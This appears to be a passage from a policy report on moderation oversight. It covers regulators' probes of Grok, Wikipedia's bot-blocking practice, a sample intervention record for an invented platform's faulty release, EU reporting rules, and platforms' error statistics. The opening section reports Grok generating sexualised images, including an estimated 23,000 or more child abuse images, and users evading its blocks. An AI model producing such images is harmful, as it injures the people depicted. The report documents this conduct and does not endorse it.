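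### What regulators did next

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened an investigation on 12 January. Other governments had issued bans and warnings, and Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) reports that California announced an investigation on the day of X's second restriction, so X's restrictions cannot be attributed to any single regulator.

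The European Commission opened its own investigation later that month. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), one of its questions is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle puts the number of such images Grok made at 23,000 or more.

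Nobody had reached a final decision by early December 2026. In October, Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of a gap in how Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Even so, after discussions with Ofcom, xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) blocked people in Britain from making or viewing pornographic images in the app.

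Bans on the images themselves have had mixed success. Minnesota's took effect on 1 August, but an appeals court suspended it on 2 October while xAI challenges it on free-speech grounds, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. Grok's own blocks apparently don't stop everyone, since xAI has begun suing users who it says evade them. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect in December, though Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than vigorously enforcing the old ones. None of these laws specifies how quickly a company must be able to switch a feature off.

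### How Wikipedia stops its bots

In all four cases only the company could stop the software, no matter how many outsiders could see the problem. On English Wikipedia, by contrast, any of several hundred volunteer administrators can block a bot, a program that edits articles automatically, without asking its owner. They can do this when a bot malfunctions or does something outside its approved task. Volunteers also run the bots, and the site's bot policy normally requires them to get approval for each task first, often after a short trial.

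The website enforces the block by refusing the bot's next edit, so the block works even if the program has crashed or the owner is asleep. People can also stop many bots without blocking them. Some bots check a particular page before they edit and halt if someone has changed it, and others halt when anyone leaves them a message. More people can use these stops, but the stops depend on the bot's own code, which may be faulty.

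Wikipedia can give many administrators the power to block bots because mistakes in using it do little harm. A bot has its own account, so blocking it doesn't silence a person, and most of its work, such as repairing links, can wait a day. The page history shows every edit, which makes damage easy to find and reverse. Each block is public, along with the administrator's name and reason, and administrators who misuse their powers can lose them.

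The weak point is a bot that protects something. Vandals would gladly stop a program that reverts vandalism, so only trusted people should be able to halt it. Someone who is losing an argument about formatting might also stop the bot that carries out the agreed version. (Edit filters have the same problem, since they too exist to keep people out.)

A company could not give every X user a button that silences Grok, because organised groups would press it constantly. Outsiders also can't inspect private chats the way they can inspect a page history. But closed systems can also stop without anyone outside knowing why. On Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, a model reviews the changes that readers suggest. It had sometimes decided within minutes, but Lawfare later noticed suggestions waiting for more than six weeks.

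Companies could still borrow a narrower practice from Wikipedia, where editors can tag a page so that bots that support the tag skip it. Apple could similarly have let each news organisation switch off summaries of its own headlines. The BBC could then have stopped the summaries in minutes instead of six weeks, and the switch would be hard to abuse because a publisher could only use it to restore its own words.

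## Recording each intervention

When Apple, OpenAI and xAI restricted their software, outsiders had to work out what had changed from announcements, test versions and experiments. A company's own staff can have to do the same a week after an emergency unless someone recorded each change as it happened. Later readers of an intervention record want different things from it.

| Reader | Purpose | Fields they need most |
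|---|---|---|
| Next shift | Take over without forgetting or undoing a change | Current setting, scope, expiry, person in charge |
| Engineers | Reverse the change and its effects | Setting before, exact start and end, affected decisions |
| Support staff | Explain a decision to the user | The decision, the rule, whether software made it, what staff have corrected |
| Lawyers | Answer a regulator or a court | Person, authority, approval, evidence available at the time |
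| Incident reviewers | Learn from the emergency | Time noticed, expected effect, actual effect |

Even basic fields can be missing, a complaint Brazil's electoral prosecutors made about Meta's evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* adds the escalation route (whom staff call if the first person doesn't answer), which platforms might overlook.

### A completed record

Suppose the invented platform releases version 42 of its moderation software to all traffic at 8:00 on a Tuesday, and 30% of removals are then wrongful. Staff stop the new version six and a half hours later. The names in this record are also invented.

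| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time noticed | 12:00 |
| Evidence | 61 of 200 removals sampled from the first hour were wrongful (normally about 6) |
| Person and authority | Ruth Meyer, on-call engineer, who may order a full halt |
| Setting before | Removals on "run"; version 42 since 8:00, version 41 until then |
| Setting after | Removals on "halt" from 14:30; version 42 still installed |
| Scope | All 40 rules in every language and region, except matching against known child abuse material |
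| Expected effect | Wrongful removals stop; up to 4,170 posts an hour wait for review |
| Expiry | 14:45 unless a second person confirms; 16:30 unless the executive extends the halt |
| Approval | Tom Parry, incident lead, at 14:34 |
| Affected decisions | List of 27,100 removals, with scores, strikes and suspensions; about 8,125 wrongful |
| Restart | Version 41 on 5% of traffic at 15:00 and on all of it at 15:30; ordered by Parry and an engineer who didn't make the repair |
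| Review | Why did the release skip the 5% stage? Why did the sample wait three hours? Why did staff take two hours to decide? Why did a login fault delay the halt by 30 minutes? |

Meyer should not have to type all this during an emergency. The stop control can automatically fill in who has logged in, what the settings were and which servers have confirmed the halt. She adds a reason, the expected effect and an expiry time, and colleagues complete the last three fields later. Anyone who makes a mistake should add a correction and leave the original entry visible, because a record that staff can rewrite without trace is poor evidence.

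Staff can easily leave out the expected effect, but recording it lets them notice when an intervention has failed. If 9,000 posts an hour joined the queue instead of the expected 4,170, the halt would be catching posts that Meyer hadn't intended to stop.

Overriding a single decision needs much less documentation. A reviewer who restores a breast cancer picture can choose a reason from a short list, and the software can store the rest.

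### What a missing field prevents

If the record didn't include version 41, engineers would have to work out which version to restore. They also couldn't use the record to sort the 27,100 removals, so reviewers would have to check every one.

Failing to record the old threshold causes similar trouble. In the riot example, staff lowered the threshold for incitement from 0.95 to 0.85 for two weeks, and the software removed 25,200 posts. Only the 11,200 that scored between the two values came down because of the change. If staff recorded only 0.85, they can't pick out those posts and have to check all 25,200, which takes nearly five days instead of a little over two. They also don't know what value to restore.

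If a temporary change has no expiry date, nobody receives a reminder to renew or end it. A new colleague who sees 0.85 can't tell whether it is an emergency setting or the normal one, and will probably leave it alone. In the example, leaving the change in place by mistake for six months would cause about 43,000 extra wrongful removals. The stop control should therefore reject any temporary change without an expiry date.

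### What EU law requires platforms to record and publish

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires a public report on moderation at least once a year, including how accurate the automated tools are and how often they may err. The largest platforms report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's post or account to send them a statement of reasons for each decision. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the statement covers the facts behind the decision, any use of automation and, where relevant, how long the restriction lasts. The German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argued in a complaint against Facebook, *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), that the statement must be specific enough for the user to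 challenge the decision effectively.

Article 24(5), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, also requires platforms to send these statements to a public database without undue delay and without personal data.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate internal logs automatically, covering situations such as a possible risk or a substantial modification. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format or particular fields, according to Claw Times' *EU AI Act Annex III logging deadline August 2026 agent compliance*. Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, requires the system's provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these probably won't cover ordinary moderation. The logs would also be a poor substitute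 for an intervention record, because software can log that a threshold changed at 14:30, but a person has to supply the reason.

### Does a platform have to announce a temporary threshold change?

None of these articles explicitly requires platforms to disclose a change to a classifier's threshold. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act comes fairly close, since platforms must describe their moderation tools in their terms and tell users about significant changes to those terms. But if the terms describe the use of classifiers without giving a threshold, a platform can change the threshold without changing the terms. Similarly, a statement of reasons can disclose that software made the decision without mentioning that the software was unusually strict that week.

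The best argument for a duty comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the templates for the public reports. It requires platforms to describe the parameters of their automated tools in words, and to explain substantive changes that alter how they calculate their figures or that "would have changed the previously-reported numbers". A lower threshold kept for months might fall under the quoted phrase, though the passage seems aimed mainly at changes in method. The templates have no field for the dates or values of a temporary setting.

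Even on the generous reading, the public might not learn about a change made on 1 July until the end of February, because platforms publish within two months of the end of each half-year.

### Reporting an incident

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. On a platform, this is most likely to matter for a system that rates moderators' work.

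The faulty release probably wouldn't trigger such a report, and the Digital Services Act imposes no general duty to report a moderation fault to a regulator. The half-yearly figures wouldn't reveal the fault either. In 184 days the invented platform removes 18.4 million posts, about 552,000 of them wrongly. The fault adds 7,300 wrongful removals, which raises the wrongful share from 3.00% to 3.04%. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, would still round to 0.97.

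The public knows about Meta's late-2025 bug only because the company chose to mention it in March 2026. Meta described it in a single sentence that gave no date, number of posts or policy area, so a user who lost a post that autumn can't tell whether the bug was responsible.

### Facebook's and TikTok's error rates

The first reports in the harmonised format came out in early 2026 and cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports from eight social networks with each other and with the public database.

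| Published figure for automated moderation | Facebook | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that were right) | 1.00 | 0.918 |
| Precision (share of removals that were right) | 0.96 | 0.976 |
| Recall (share of violations that the software caught) | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Breakdown | By language | By country |

TikTok's software seems to catch nearly twice the share of violations that Facebook's does, but its accuracy is lower. The most likely explanation is that the companies counted different things.

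Accuracy depends heavily on how many innocent posts are counted. If the invented platform's software removed only half of the violating posts, its recall would be 50%, but its accuracy would be 99% because it correctly leaves millions of innocent posts alone. Its accuracy would still be 98% if it removed nothing.

Readers can check the published figures against each other in the same way. If Facebook's three figures describe one set of posts, no more than about 1% of those posts broke a rule. TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the content it counted broke a rule. Facebook therefore seems to have measured its software on something like everything people post, and TikTok on little more than the material it removed.

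Other figures support this reading of TikTok's recall. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that software acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, the same number that TikTok gives as recall. This appears to be the software's share of the violations TikTok found, and it would stay high even if TikTok missed most violations. YouTube gives a recall of 0.0015 for users' posts. Taken literally, this means its software misses more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, so YouTube probably used yet another definition.

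A single company's figures can also disagree. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision on Facebook at more than 90%, and Meta concluded that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% by mid-2026. The European figure of 0.96 implies fewer than half as many mistakes. These figures can all be right, because the European one covers automatic removals and the others cover all removals worldwide. The invented platform's 3% error rate is optimistic compared with Meta's worldwide rate. At Meta's rate, the platform would make about 9,000 wrongful removals a day instead of 3,000.

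Comparisons over time have similar problems. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. Six months later it reported 112 million removals, with 97.6% of the automated ones correct. TikTok had begun to include comments in its count, so the apparent tripling of the error rate may be misleading. The next report, for the first half of 2026, is probably easier to compare. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, gives about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them by software without human review, a share that had barely changed.

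Maynard's public dashboard conveniently puts the figures of 33 services side by side, but it leaves out the platforms' explanatory notes, which are essential for these measures. It would help more if platforms published their counts of correct removals, wrongful removals, missed violations and innocent posts left up, along with how they chose the posts they checked. Readers could then calculate any of the measures themselves.

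### What the public database can show

The database should make up for some of these weaknesses because it contains a dated entry for each decision. The eight networks submitted 630 million entries for the half-year. But Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok listed 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms in its own report, while the database had 169 million. Facebook reported extensive automated moderation, yet none of its database entries was marked as fully automated.

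Late entries make it hard to follow an emergency as it happens. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. TikTok also submitted nothing on 36 days.

YouTube's entries usually arrived within a day, and they include an unusually large two-day spike in mid-November 2025. The spike could reflect a spam attack, a faulty classifier or a deliberate change of settings, and readers can't tell from the entries which it was. Outsiders can't examine the posts either, because the entries contain no personal data and don't link to specific content. A public note saying whether YouTube had changed a setting on those days would have been more informative than millions more entries.

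### Keeping evidence of war crimes

Some removed posts are evidence. A video of soldiers shooting prisoners may break a platform's rules on graphic violence and still be the best record of a crime.

Meta keeps removed content for one year. In December 2023, in its first decisions on the war between Israel and Hamas, the Oversight Board urged the company to identify material related to possible war crimes, crimes against humanity and other grave violations, preserve it for longer and make it easier to access. Meta had promised earlier that year to write a protocol for this and said the protocol was nearly finished. The Board wanted Meta to apply it during the war.

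Identifying the material is harder than storing it. If all 25,200 posts removed in the riot example were 20-megabyte videos, they would take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But classifiers sort posts by the rule they break, and "graphic violence" covers car accidents as well as massacres. Intervention records can narrow the search because they list each crisis measure's date, place and rule. When staff lower a threshold in a war zone, they should also stop the timer that deletes removed posts after 30 days, so that specialists can decide later what to keep.

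Investigators need the original file, because a compressed copy may have lost the details that show where and when it was filmed. They also need the upload time, the account, and a fingerprint of the file computed when the platform stored it, so that a court can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the file since.

### Full records and privacy

The list of 27,100 removals identifies people, which makes it both useful and dangerous. It would connect accounts with accusations of fraud, many of them false, and with medical pictures and political opinions. Stored war footage may show victims who never agreed to appear, or witnesses a government would like to find.

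Deleting everything early would protect these people from leaks but leave some of them without a remedy. Users in the EU have at least six months to complain to a platform, and an independent dispute body can then take up to 180 days to decide a very complex case. A log deleted after six months could be gone before the dispute was over.

The platform can reduce the conflict by storing the information in separate places. The intervention record needs to include only the number of each decision. A second, restricted table links those numbers to accounts, and keeping it for 18 months would be long enough for nearly all disputes. The history of settings contains no user data, so the platform could keep it for five years, the period the law already requires for published transparency reports. The platform can replace staff names with job titles after the 18 months.

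War footage needs a different arrangement because investigations can last for decades. The platform should store it where moderators and advertisers can't search it, and record every access. A court in a repressive country might still order the company to hand over videos of protesters, so the platform should keep such material only for specific crises and, where it can, outside the countries concerned. Keeping every removed post indefinitely would expose far more people for little extra benefit.

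### Disclosure and abuse

Platforms often object that publishing their settings would help spammers and extremists, and for some information this is clearly true. If a platform announced at 14:30 that it had halted its spam rule, spammers would post more spam in the next hour. A list of the signals a classifier relies on would also help them for as long as it stayed accurate.

The objection is much weaker for a lowered threshold. Someone who learns that software now removes posts scoring above 0.85 still can't see their own post's score, and stricter enforcement gives them no gap to exploit. Users also benefit from knowing about the change. A journalist whose footage is removed during a war will be more willing to appeal if told in the notice that the software was on a temporary, less reliable setting. Researchers benefit too. Facebook's emergency ranking changes in 2020 complicated a major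 experiment on its feed, and a dated public list of those changes would have let readers take them into account from the start.

A reasonable compromise is to announce stricter or looser rules when they begin and to report halts once they are over. The public entry would give the rule, the region, the dates, the direction of the change and the estimated number of wrongful decisions. Regulators and independent auditors could see the exact values in confidence. After the faulty release, the platform could have announced that evening that an update had wrongly removed about 7,300 more posts than usual between 8:00 and 14:30, and that staff had restored the earlier version.

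Public entries could still reveal a pattern over time, such as the spam rule failing whenever traffic surges. Publishing only quarterly totals of spam halts would hide this pattern, and few innocent users would lose much from the delay.
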